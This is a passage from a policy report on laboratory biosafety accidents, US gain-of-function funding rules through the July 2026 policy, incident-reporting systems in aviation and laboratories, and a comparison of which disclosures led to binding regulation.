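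### The accidents of 2014 and 2015

In June 2014 CDC, which enforced the select agent rules for human pathogens, disclosed a serious lapse at one of its own laboratories. Staff had treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals to kill them, then sent the material to colleagues in less protected rooms without waiting long enough to see whether anything would grow. Dozens of workers were offered antibiotics or a vaccine, and none fell ill.

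On 1 July a government scientist found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in an FDA cold-storage room on the NIH campus. Two of the vials held live virus. ContagionLive's *Is the U.S. a Pandora's box of laboratory biosafety failures?* reports that NIH employees learned of the discovery from press releases.

A third case became public on 11 July. Earlier that year, a CDC laboratory had accidentally contaminated a sample of fairly mild bird flu with H5N1, a strain that has killed about half the people known to have caught it. CDC sent the sample to an Agriculture Department laboratory, where staff became suspicious when their chickens died. They told CDC in May, but CDC's director did not hear until July. He then stopped all shipments of biological material from the agency's high-containment laboratories.

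In the next disclosed incident, in May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland found that anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, could still grow. Dugway was supposed to have killed it with radiation. Nautilus' *Infected Monkeys and Other Cautionary Tales From the Biolab* (2015) reported the Pentagon's initial admission that live anthrax had gone to several states and an American airbase in South Korea. The Pentagon eventually traced shipments to nearly 200 laboratories, including some in every state, though again nobody fell ill. Dugway had been sending out such samples for about a decade and had tested too little of each batch to reliably detect a few surviving spores.

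The government had dealt with this mistake before, in 2005, when a Maryland institute paid a $150,000 fine after sending live spores of a select agent to a research facility that had asked for dead cells. The fine set no rule for how other laboratories should prove that their samples were dead.

In January 2017 the government changed the select agent regulations to address what went wrong at CDC and Dugway. Laboratories must now show that their method of killing an agent works, test the result, and investigate and report failures. Those accidents are as closely tied to a binding American rule as any in this history. The government wrote the rule even though no one had died, and it did not need a new Act of Congress. The rule also covers the kind of mistake that probably caused the Beijing SARS infections in 2004.

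### Why 2014 also led to a funding pause

The accidents of 2014 also revived a dispute about "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Many such experiments are harmless, but in 2011 two groups announced that they had made a deadly virus easier to spread. The groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

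Supporters argued that the work would show which mutations to look for in wild birds and would help vaccine makers prepare. Critics replied that the same mutations might never arise in nature, and that an accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. A federal advisory board first asked the journals to leave out details, then changed its mind. Influenza researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year. In 2012, the government adopted a policy for reviewing research that could be misused, but the dispute about accidents continued.

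The events of 2014 strengthened the critics' argument because supporters had relied on the quality of the best laboratories, and CDC's were supposed to be among them. In July a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch cited the three accidents in a call to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens, pending a proper assessment of the risks. Other scientists organised to defend the research.

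On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would not fund new gain-of-function work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or easier to spread through the air. MERS is a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus related to the SARS virus. The White House mentioned the recent accidents when it explained the decision. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH later let 10 of them resume.

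None of the accidents had come from an experiment to make a virus more transmissible, so the pause did not address what had gone wrong. The evidence that the accidents influenced the pause is its timing. The government had known about the ferret experiments for three years without stopping the funding, then paused it within months of the accidents. European governments had followed the same scientific dispute but had not had similar accidents, and they did not impose a similar pause. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, because critics already had a proposal and the embarrassing accidents gave officials a reason to take it up.

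The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a review framework. NIH had to refer a proposal to a department panel if it expected the work to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could spread widely in people and cause serious disease. The panel weighed the risks against the benefits before NIH decided whether to fund the work. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years, which could mean that such experiments were rare or that NIH referred too few of them.

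### Why Congress acted on attacks and agencies on accidents

Congress passed new laws after Harris's order and the anthrax letters, but left agencies to respond to the accidents. Deliberate acts raised questions about crime and national security, and both parties wanted to be seen to act on those. The number of victims doesn't fully explain the difference, since Harris hurt nobody either. The agencies also needed Congress less by the time the accidents occurred, because the 2002 Act already let them regulate safety as well as security. Similarly, Britain's general safety law had made it easier to regulate laboratories after the Birmingham smallpox case.

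The programme's origin still affects what it covers. Officials chose the original list largely by asking what a terrorist might use. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis has infected many laboratory workers, but it is not on the list because it would make a poor weapon. A laboratory can therefore have a serious accident with a pathogen that the select agent rules do not cover.

### A suspected leak

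The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in late 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city whose Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses. NIH had funded some of that work through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit organisation. Some scientists and officials suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think the evidence points to animals sold at a market there. American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. Ross and Harper observed in 2023 that the source was undetermined but that fear of a laboratory origin had already revived calls for regulation.

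Congress acted on that fear in December 2022. In a spending law, it restricted funding for research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries such as China and told the White House to review its policies on risky research. In 2023 the federal advisory board on biosecurity concluded that the 2017 framework was too narrow.

The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It replaced short lists of pathogens with much longer ones and gave scientists and their universities the first responsibility for spotting risky projects. Experiments that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen also needed a government review. The policy was only partly a response to COVID-19. In January 2020, before the pandemic's origin became a political issue in the United States, officials had asked the board to re-examine the 2017 framework. The pandemic then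 made the subject more urgent and drew in many politicians who had never been interested in influenza experiments.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the Biden policy was due to take effect. The order went further than that policy by suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government had a new policy, and it stopped funding for such research in countries of concern. The president had long said that COVID-19 came from the Wuhan institute, and the White House cited that belief when it explained the order.

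NIH issued two notices, including its *Implementation Update*, telling researchers how it would carry out the order. By 2026 it had paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

### The policy of July 2026

The order allowed 120 days for a replacement policy, but the White House did not approve one until 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating one that has died out. The ban also covers "mirror organisms", which would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has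 made one yet, but immune systems might not recognise them.

Applying the ban takes several steps:

1. Before applying for money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project falls within the definition or might do so.
2. If it might, the scientist and a panel of at least five experts at the university analyse the risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, they must also plan how to keep it from becoming banned research.
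3. A new government-wide review body advises the agency, normally within 90 days.
4. If funded work starts to look like banned research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The review body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work was outside the definition. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal grants immediately and be barred from new life science funding for up to five years. These penalties are much heavier than the one NIH could threaten in 1976, which was the loss of a single grant.

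Much of this system was not yet working in late November 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* included notices from mid-November in its list of changes but still told researchers to watch for guidance.

| Measure | Position in late November 2026 | Whom it covers |
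|---|---|---|
| Select agent regulations | In force, and unchanged by the July policy | Anyone who holds a listed agent |
| NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA | In force, with a replacement in draft | Institutions with NIH money for such work |
| Pause on suspected dangerous gain-of-function research | In force since 2025 | Federally funded projects |
| July 2026 ban and reviews | Issued, with NIH's detailed requirements still awaited | Institutions with federal money for life sciences |
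| Purchases of synthetic DNA from approved suppliers | Compulsory from July 2027 | Recipients of NIH money |

The draft replacement for the NIH Guidelines may matter more for ordinary accidents than the ban does. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending rules written for recombinant DNA to all biohazards, including natural pathogens. Institutions would also have to report any incident in a level 3 or 4 laboratory and any escape that could endanger the community (NIH, 2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH had not announced a decision by late November.

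### The case for and against the new rules

The best argument for a ban is that a very unlikely accident can still be unacceptable if it might kill millions of people. Most laboratory accidents infect one worker or nobody, but it could be far worse if a virus that scientists had made both deadly and contagious escaped. The accidents of 2014 showed that even well-funded government laboratories make basic mistakes. This argument does not depend on where COVID-19 came from.

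Officials also defend the new procedures. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes the earlier policies as complex and subjective and the new one as a single clear standard with impartial review. Taking the review away from the agency that wants to fund a project is sensible because it avoids the kind of conflict of interest that Britain had to correct at Pirbright. But the new body is less independent than its name suggests, since the funding agencies must set it up and its advice does not bind them.

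The claim that the rules are clear is weaker. Researchers often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test a treatment, and this changes which species the virus infects. Government funding for such research would depend on whether the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences", a phrase that reasonable reviewers could interpret very differently. Under a footnote, reviewers must also weigh the possible medical benefits, which is hard to reconcile with a flat prohibition.

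Some people who want stricter rules share this worry. Lipsitch told reporters, in an article Huxiu published in Chinese, that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said it was designed to discourage infectious disease research in general. The tuberculosis projects give her claim some support. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so these experiments seem unlikely to start a pandemic, yet the pause had already stopped them for more than a year.

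Microbiologists also fear that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather the government spent money on safer facilities and training. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and offers a faster review in emergencies, but researchers often cannot tell in advance which basic experiment will lead to a vaccine.

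Ross and Harper object more broadly that new rules may not address the causes of most accidents. The ban would not have prevented the infection at Texas A&M, the shipments from Dugway or the loss of the smallpox vials, because those cases involved poor supervision, inadequate testing and a missing inventory. The 2017 rule on killing pathogens or the draft NIH reporting duties would do more to address such failures than a ban on a small class of experiments.

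Like the 1976 NIH Guidelines, the July policy does not bind companies that take no federal money. The White House "strongly encouraged" such companies to adopt similar checks and warned that those that did not might be ineligible for federal money later. It acknowledged that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new law.

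## Do reporting systems bring near misses to light?

Reporting duties like those NIH proposed in 2026 prevent accidents only if somebody acts on the reports. Several accidents covered here, including the explosions at Texas Tech and the University of Hawaii, followed near misses that people had noticed. American aviation has collected reports of near misses nationally since 1976. Laboratory reporting systems are much smaller, and their counts are hard to interpret because a laboratory that reports many incidents may be careless or may just be honest about them.

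### Why people ignore near misses

A near miss can reveal the same fault as an accident without the harm, but people often take the good outcome as proof that they were safe. Suppose a shortcut causes a disaster one time in ten. A team that takes it five times has a 59% chance of avoiding disaster, and if it does, its members may come to believe from experience that the shortcut is safe.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people judge decisions that end well by luck. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated the manager of a fictional spacecraft project, who had made questionable decisions under pressure of time and money. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design fault appeared after launch, but the position of the sun happened to save the mission. In the third, the mission failed. The manager's decisions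 were the same in all three, yet participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly higher in both cases than after the failure.

Dillon and Tinsley then asked people to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. The researchers concluded that the near misses had mainly made the choice feel less risky, though a little more confidence might be reasonable, since surviving earlier storms is some evidence that the next one is survivable.

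These decisions were hypothetical, so nobody's career or life depended on them. How a near miss is described also matters. In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported that near misses made people more cautious when the description stressed how close the disaster had come. A reporting system might therefore help by describing what nearly happened as well as counting events.

### The warning before TWA flight 514

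On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. A controller cleared it for the approach, and the crew took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only closer to the airport. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, according to Werfelman (2024).

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, which had set up a programme that January to let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. United warned its own pilots about the approach, but pilots at other airlines did not hear of it.

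NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) reports that United also notified the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). United had contacted the Dulles tower but saw no need to recommend changes. TWA itself had told the FAA in 1970 that confusion over such clearances could be disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December, then cancelled it six months later. So the FAA had warnings from both airlines but no reliable way to connect them or pass them on to every pilot.

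### How aviation collects near misses

The crash strengthened the case for a national system of incident data. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, people had already called for one at the hearings that led to the FAA's creation in 1958. The FAA announced a reporting programme in May 1975 but soon asked NASA to run it, because pilots and controllers were afraid to confess mistakes to an agency that could punish them. NASA had no such power. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

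Anyone involved in a flight can send NASA a report. Two analysts read it within five working days, and one may call the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter, returns the part of the form with the name on it as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. If a report describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA alerts whoever can fix it but cannot order them to do so. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that marked closed pavement beside a runway.

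Reporters also get limited immunity, a form of "safe harbour", which is a legal promise to spare people some or all penalties if they report promptly. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
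- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. NASA says the reports considerably influenced a 1981 rule against distracting conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

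The reports can reveal that a hazard exists, but not how common it is. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports. The FAA points out that even senior pilots often misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence, that some people report mainly to protect themselves, and that many events go unreported. The totals also depend on how much people fly. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

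### What laboratories must report

Canada has one compulsory reporting system for all licensed work with human pathogens and toxins. The United States has no equivalent system and instead has separate reporting duties for select agents and for research covered by the NIH Guidelines.

| | US select agents | NIH Guidelines | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Anyone who holds a listed agent, including a hospital that finds one in a patient's sample | Institutions that the Guidelines cover | Every licensed facility |
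| What triggers a report | A theft, loss or release | A significant accident, illness, problem or breach of the Guidelines | Exposure to a pathogen in risk group 2 or higher, and some incidents without exposure |
| Deadline | Immediately | Immediately for certain exposures, otherwise 30 days | Without delay |
| Who sees the reports | The health and agriculture departments, and the FBI for thefts and losses | NIH | The Public Health Agency of Canada |
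| What the public sees | Annual totals | Reports released after records requests | An annual analysis that names no facility |
| Count for 2024 | 273 releases, 9 losses and no thefts | Apparently not published | 185 reports, including 71 confirmed exposures |
| Main cause recorded | Work outside a safety cabinet (2018 figures) | Apparently not published | Human error or rule-breaking |

Most reports of select agent releases in the United States come from laboratories that are not registered with the Federal Select Agent Program. The programme found that these laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases in 2024 and accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. They are mostly diagnostic laboratories, such as those in hospitals. A technician may open a culture on an ordinary bench without knowing that it contains *Brucella*, the bacterium that causes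 brucellosis. When tests identify it, the hospital has to check everyone who might have breathed it in.

The causes recorded in earlier years fit this pattern. *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs*, which the campaign group Judicial Watch based on documents it obtained, breaks down 193 releases in 2018 by cause. In 138, people had handled the agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. The next most common cause was failure of protective clothing and masks, with 22. The annual report for 2024 lists typical causes but gives no count for each.

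A reported "loss" also may not mean that material is still missing. Of the nine losses in 2024, eight came from poor record-keeping, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory, and laboratories recovered the missing material in the other. In September 2026, the government proposed a separate form for reporting the discovery of an agent that nobody knew was there. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, laboratories had been reporting these discoveries on the form for thefts, losses and releases.

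The NIH system gives institutions more discretion. NIH's *FAQs on Incident Reporting* (2022) requires an immediate report if a spill or accident clearly exposes someone in a level 2 laboratory, or may have exposed someone at level 3 or 4. An older version, NIH's *FAQs about Incident Reporting*, says that minor spills of low-risk agents generally do not need a report if staff cleaned them up and nothing escaped containment. The older version also makes the institution, its biosafety committee, its safety officer and the lead scientist all responsible for reporting, and lets the institution decide which of them files the report. This flexibility avoids duplicate reports, but each person may assume that someone else has filed one.

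Canada's system provides the most information about causes because each facility must follow up an exposure report with the results of its investigation. Tran and colleagues report that the 71 confirmed exposures in 2024 affected 132 people and led to one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. An exposure can have several causes. Human factors, meaning mistakes or deliberate shortcuts, contributed to 62% of the exposures, and problems with written procedures contributed to 38%. Facilities took a median of five days to report, although the law requires them to report "without delay".

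Canada also records events in which nobody was exposed. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 355 confirmed events of this kind from 2016 to 2022, almost as many as the 361 confirmed exposures.

### More dangerous, or more honest?

The number of reports depends both on how many incidents happen and on what share of them people report. Imagine two laboratories of the same size doing similar work:

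| | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Laboratory B | 60 | 20% | 12 |

Laboratory B has three times as many incidents as A, but A files 50% more reports. An outsider who sees only the last column would send inspectors to A instead of B. The outsider could conclude that A has more incidents only if they knew that A's reporting rate was less than 1.5 times B's, and in this example it is 4.5 times B's.

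Comparing one laboratory's reports over time has the same problem. Suppose B trains its staff, cuts its incidents to 50 and persuades people to report 60% of them. B is now safer, but it files 30 reports instead of 12, so its record looks two and a half times as bad. If its funder punishes it for the increase, staff will learn to report less.

Real incident rates are just as ambiguous. Government-run public health laboratories in Canada reported an average of about 165 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences a year from 2016 to 2023, against about 12 in private industry. Tran and colleagues know of no study showing that practices in public laboratories are riskier, and suggest that the small number of licences may distort the rate. Licences are also a poor measure of activity, since one may cover far more people and experiments than another. Private companies may have fewer accidents, do less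 risky work or report a smaller share of their accidents.

In the United States, reported releases of select agents rose from 158 in 2020, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021), to 273 in 2024. The programme recorded one illness in 2020, one in 2023 and none in 2024. Better reporting or more testing of patients' samples may explain part of the rise, since much more dangerous laboratories might have caused more illness. But illnesses are too rare for this to be strong evidence.

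Some comparisons are more reliable because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to report an incident. A hospital that identifies a select agent in a patient's sample must report the identification separately, which gives officials a reason to ask whether any staff were exposed. This may help explain why unregistered laboratories file so many release reports. Anonymous surveys can also estimate how many incidents go unreported, as one did in Belgium. A large laboratory that reports no minor incidents for years deserves attention too. While Texas A&M was not reporting its infections, it would have looked safe to anyone who judged it by its reports.

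### Confidentiality and publication

People report more when they do not expect punishment. In 2001, a new Danish law made aviation reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, says that Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year under the law, up from 15 the year before. Recorded cases of aircraft coming too close together also rose, from at most 15 a year to between 40 and 50. The true number of such cases is unlikely to have tripled so quickly, so controllers had probably not been reporting most of them.

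Confidentiality alone may not be enough to get people to report. The American select agent programme's confidential hotline has received no more than five reports in any year since 2015. This may partly be because far fewer people work with select agents than in aviation, and because laboratories already have to report releases by law. But the hotline also goes to officials who investigate wrongdoing, while aviation's reports go to NASA. A worker who calls the hotline is accusing an employer or a colleague, and gets no immunity for admitting a mistake.

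Confidential systems can also protect organisations that ought to face pressure. Between 2001 and 2004, NASA surveyed thousands of pilots by telephone to estimate how often safety problems occurred, which its voluntary reports could not show. In 2007 it refused to give the results to the Associated Press, partly because they might harm airlines' business and public confidence in them. After members of Congress protested, NASA released an edited version on 31 December. The survey had flaws and may not have represented all pilots. NASA had promised confidentiality to protect pilots, and its argument about the airlines' business had nothing to do with that promise.

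Outside pressure also led the select agent programme to publish its figures. *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents* (Steenhuysen, 2016) notes that the programme began doing so only after the 2014 accidents at federal laboratories had drawn heavy criticism. Individual reports remain hard to obtain because the U.S. Code exempts notifications of releases, losses and thefts from federal freedom of information requests, mainly for security reasons. The Sunshine Project got its Texas A&M records under state law instead. Reports to NIH are less protected, and NIH (2022) released a large batch, including one that named the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, as its source.

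The evidence for publishing reports is stronger for companies than for individual workers. The Toxics Release Inventory seems to have led some firms to cut pollution, and outsiders could check some of the reported figures against air monitors. In a laboratory, often only the person who made a mistake knows about it, and that person can choose not to report it.

Aviation partly avoids the conflict by publishing what happened while hiding who reported it. NASA puts many of the edited accounts in a public database and prints some in a monthly newsletter, so pilots can learn from others' mistakes. This works less well for dangerous pathogens because so few places handle them. In 2024, only eight organisations registered for select agents had approval to work at biosafety level 4. Even with the names removed, an account of an Ebola accident could have come from only a few laboratories, and colleagues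 could probably guess who was involved. Canada instead publishes combined figures, which protect the people involved but give technicians elsewhere much less to learn from than pilots get from NASA's accounts.

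## Which features made disclosures consequential?

Reporting systems can reveal incidents, but disclosure often changes nothing. A comparison of twelve of the cases covered so far suggests that no single feature decides whether a binding rule follows. Binding rules usually came when investigators had traced the incident to a particular site, the existing rules had a gap, and somebody had the power to fill it. Harm to outsiders made a rule more likely, but two of the six binding rules in the comparison followed incidents that harmed no outsiders.

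### What researchers have found about rules after disasters

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) describes a common "tragedy narrative" in which a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond by regulating. Most of the research complicates this story.

John Kingdon based his account of policy windows on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He thought a disaster needed an "accompaniment", such as an existing worry, a ready proposal or another disaster. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, recounts one of his examples. Every transport expert who mentioned air accidents did so in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a DC-10 crash in Chicago within months of each other. A second crash can suggest a trend when the first alone might have looked like a fluke.

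In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland tested the idea more systematically by studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded each event's deaths and damage and how many people it might affect, then measured how much more attention the subject received afterwards. But more attention does not necessarily lead to legislation, and he did not analyse what people said about the events.

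He also found that visible damage affects who speaks up. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and oil companies less often. After the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which killed nobody and did no visible damage, the nuclear industry was keen to testify and argued that the reactor's backup systems had worked. NIH's director similarly stressed that the UCSF breach had hurt nobody.

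Birkland originally thought that disasters helped policymakers learn what had gone wrong, a subject he took up in *Lessons of Disaster* (2006). By 2019 he considered this view "at best incomplete". Congress passed the Patriot Act before any commission had studied the attacks of 11 September 2001, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. After school shootings, people blamed guns, video games, parents and much else, but Congress mostly increased penalties and funded school security, because it could legislate on those.

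The American drug law of 1938 is a useful case because a drafter of the original bill wrote its history. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a new antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) counts 105 deaths. The company had checked the product's appearance, flavour and smell, but not its safety. Federal officials could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", a word reserved for solutions in alcohol.

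A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress since 1933. The FDA says the public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress". Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, thought instead that some new law had nearly always been likely, and that the deaths led directly to one important addition, the requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it. None of the earlier bills had included this requirement, and he thought the disaster might well have happened even if one of them had passed. Cavers admitted that he was a biased judge, but his claim about the addition fits the sequence of the bills.

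Officials also chose which victims to publicize. *Power to the People or to the Professionals* (Melnick, 2011) reviews a later book by Daniel Carpenter, one of the two researchers who described the tragedy narrative. Carpenter found that most of the dead were African-American men who had taken the drug for venereal disease, while the FDA drew attention to a young white girl from Oklahoma. The agency used the deaths to revive a bill it already wanted.

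The broadest comparison is *Policy Shock*, edited by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, which covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its last chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen et al., 2017), concludes that some crises bring little change and some rules need no crisis. Hurricane Katrina may have brought little change, and the American programme to control acid rain was created in 1990 without a crisis.

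*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), a talk on the same project, lists what separates significant reforms from cosmetic ones. In the significant cases, officials already want a reform that opponents have blocked, the harm is severe and has clear victims and villains, people feel that it could happen to them, advocates tell a persuasive story about it, and similar crises recur. Balleisen also warned that the process often takes a decade or more, so the three-year limit below will miss some slow reforms.

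### Twelve cases compared

The table includes some incidents that led to binding rules, some that led to guidelines and some that led to nothing. "Partly" under inquiries means the only inquiry was a legislative hearing, an investigation by a regulator or local authority, or an investigation by people with a conflict of interest. Concealment counts only if the public learned of it within three years. The last column covers about three years after the incident became public.

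| Case | Outsiders harmed | Source attributed within a year | Disclosed by someone other than the operator | Independent public inquiry | Agency or draft rule already in place | Concealment exposed | Support from the regulated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Louis and Camden, 1901 | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No | No | Yes | Binding rule |
| London smallpox, 1973 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Guideline |
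| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | No incident | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Guideline |
| UCSF, 1977 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Divided | Guideline |
| Birmingham smallpox, 1978 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | Binding rule |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Neither |
| Institute, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | No | No | Binding rule |
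| Singapore SARS, 2003 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear | Binding rule |
| Texas A&M, 2007 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Guideline |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Binding rule |
| UCLA, 2008 | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | Neither |
| CDC and Dugway, 2014–15 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear | Binding rule |

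Several of these entries are debatable. The recombinant DNA guidelines became binding in Cambridge within three years, though not nationally. At Birmingham the hospital suspected smallpox, but the laboratory's own director identified the virus. NIH would probably have made the UCSF guideline revision anyway, for scientific reasons.

### Harm to outsiders

Four of the six incidents that harmed outsiders led to binding rules, compared with two of the other six. Harm to outsiders seems to have made binding rules more likely, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. Singapore passed a law even though the student infected with SARS did not infect anyone else, and American officials tightened the select agent rules after anthrax shipments that made no one ill. The deaths in London led only to a voluntary scheme, and the deaths at Sverdlovsk led to nothing.

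The number of victims explains even less. Britain relied on voluntary measures after two deaths in London, but regulated after one at Birmingham. Whether other people felt threatened may matter more. Balleisen points out that a crisis can feel close because it happened nearby or because it involves similar technology or institutions. That would explain why the small leak at Institute, West Virginia, overcame objections in Congress that thousands of deaths at Bhopal had not. It would also explain why Sheri Sangji's death at UCLA, which frightened chemists but not the people living near the campus, led to a prosecution but no new law.

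### Attribution

Every binding rule in the table came after the harm had been at least partly traced to its source. In 1901 the tracing was only partial. Investigators linked the St Louis deaths to a particular batch of antitoxin, but Camden's health board denied that vaccine was to blame. Two outbreaks outside the table fit the pattern. Britain made no rule after the smallpox outbreak of 1966, and no government made one after the influenza outbreak of 1977, because nobody had established that a laboratory was responsible.

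A disclosure could be consequential without a full explanation of the incident, as long as people knew which site had failed. Investigators never agreed on how smallpox reached Janet Parker, or on which organisation at Pirbright had released the foot-and-mouth virus. But knowing the site was not enough to make a disclosure consequential, since nobody doubted where the UCSF or UCLA incidents had happened.

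The reaction to COVID-19 is an exception. The origin of the virus remains unproved, yet Congress restricted funding for some foreign research in 2022, and the White House later banned funding for a class of experiments. A suspicion shared by enough powerful people can therefore have effects similar to those of an established cause. But a suspicion doesn't identify a specific failure to correct, and the resulting ban targeted a type of research rather than a known cause.

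### Who disclosed the incident

Outsiders disclosed five of the incidents in the table. Two led to binding rules, two to guidelines and one to nothing, so the outcomes show no pattern. Scientists' disclosure of their own worries about recombinant DNA led to guidelines within two years.

Outside disclosure mattered earlier in the process, because an incident that stays secret cannot lead to a rule change. Without a reporter's telephone call and a campaign group's records requests, the UCSF and Texas A&M incidents would probably not be in the table. What happens once an incident is public seems to depend on other features.

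### Independent inquiries

London, Singapore and Pirbright had the most independent inquiries. Singapore and Pirbright led to binding rules, but after London the government adopted much weaker measures than its inquiry had recommended. The other four cases with binding rules had less independent investigations.

Inquiries may have a clearer effect on what a rule contains. In Singapore, the panel criticised the lack of inventories and audits, and the law then required both. Britain gave a different regulator responsibility for animal pathogens because Sir Bill Callaghan had recommended it. By contrast, Congress passed the Patriot Act without waiting for a commission, and used much of it for older purposes. But officials can diagnose a failure without a public inquiry, as they did before writing the 2017 American rule on inactivating pathogens.

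Balleisen asks whether a permanent investigative body would do better than commissions appointed after each crisis. His main example is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes and was the model for the Chemical Safety Board. A permanent body can start investigating at once and later check whether anyone followed its recommendations. It can also lose its funding, as the Chemical Safety Board nearly has several times.

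### An agency or a draft rule

Five of the six binding rules followed incidents in fields where an agency or at least a partly developed proposal already existed. The exception is the Biologics Control Act of 1902, for which nobody seems to have prepared a bill beforehand. This pattern is the table's closest match to Kingdon's theory, but an agency or draft was clearly not sufficient. No binding rule followed the UCSF breach, even though Congress had several bills before it and NIH was already overseeing the research.

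The agency's powers also influenced what kind of rule followed. NIH could attach conditions to grants, so it used them to control recombinant DNA research. Britain controlled work with dangerous pathogens through regulations because its safety regulator could enforce them under the 1974 Act. Birkland saw something similar after school shootings, when Congress chose among the measures it could pass rather than trying to address everything people had blamed.

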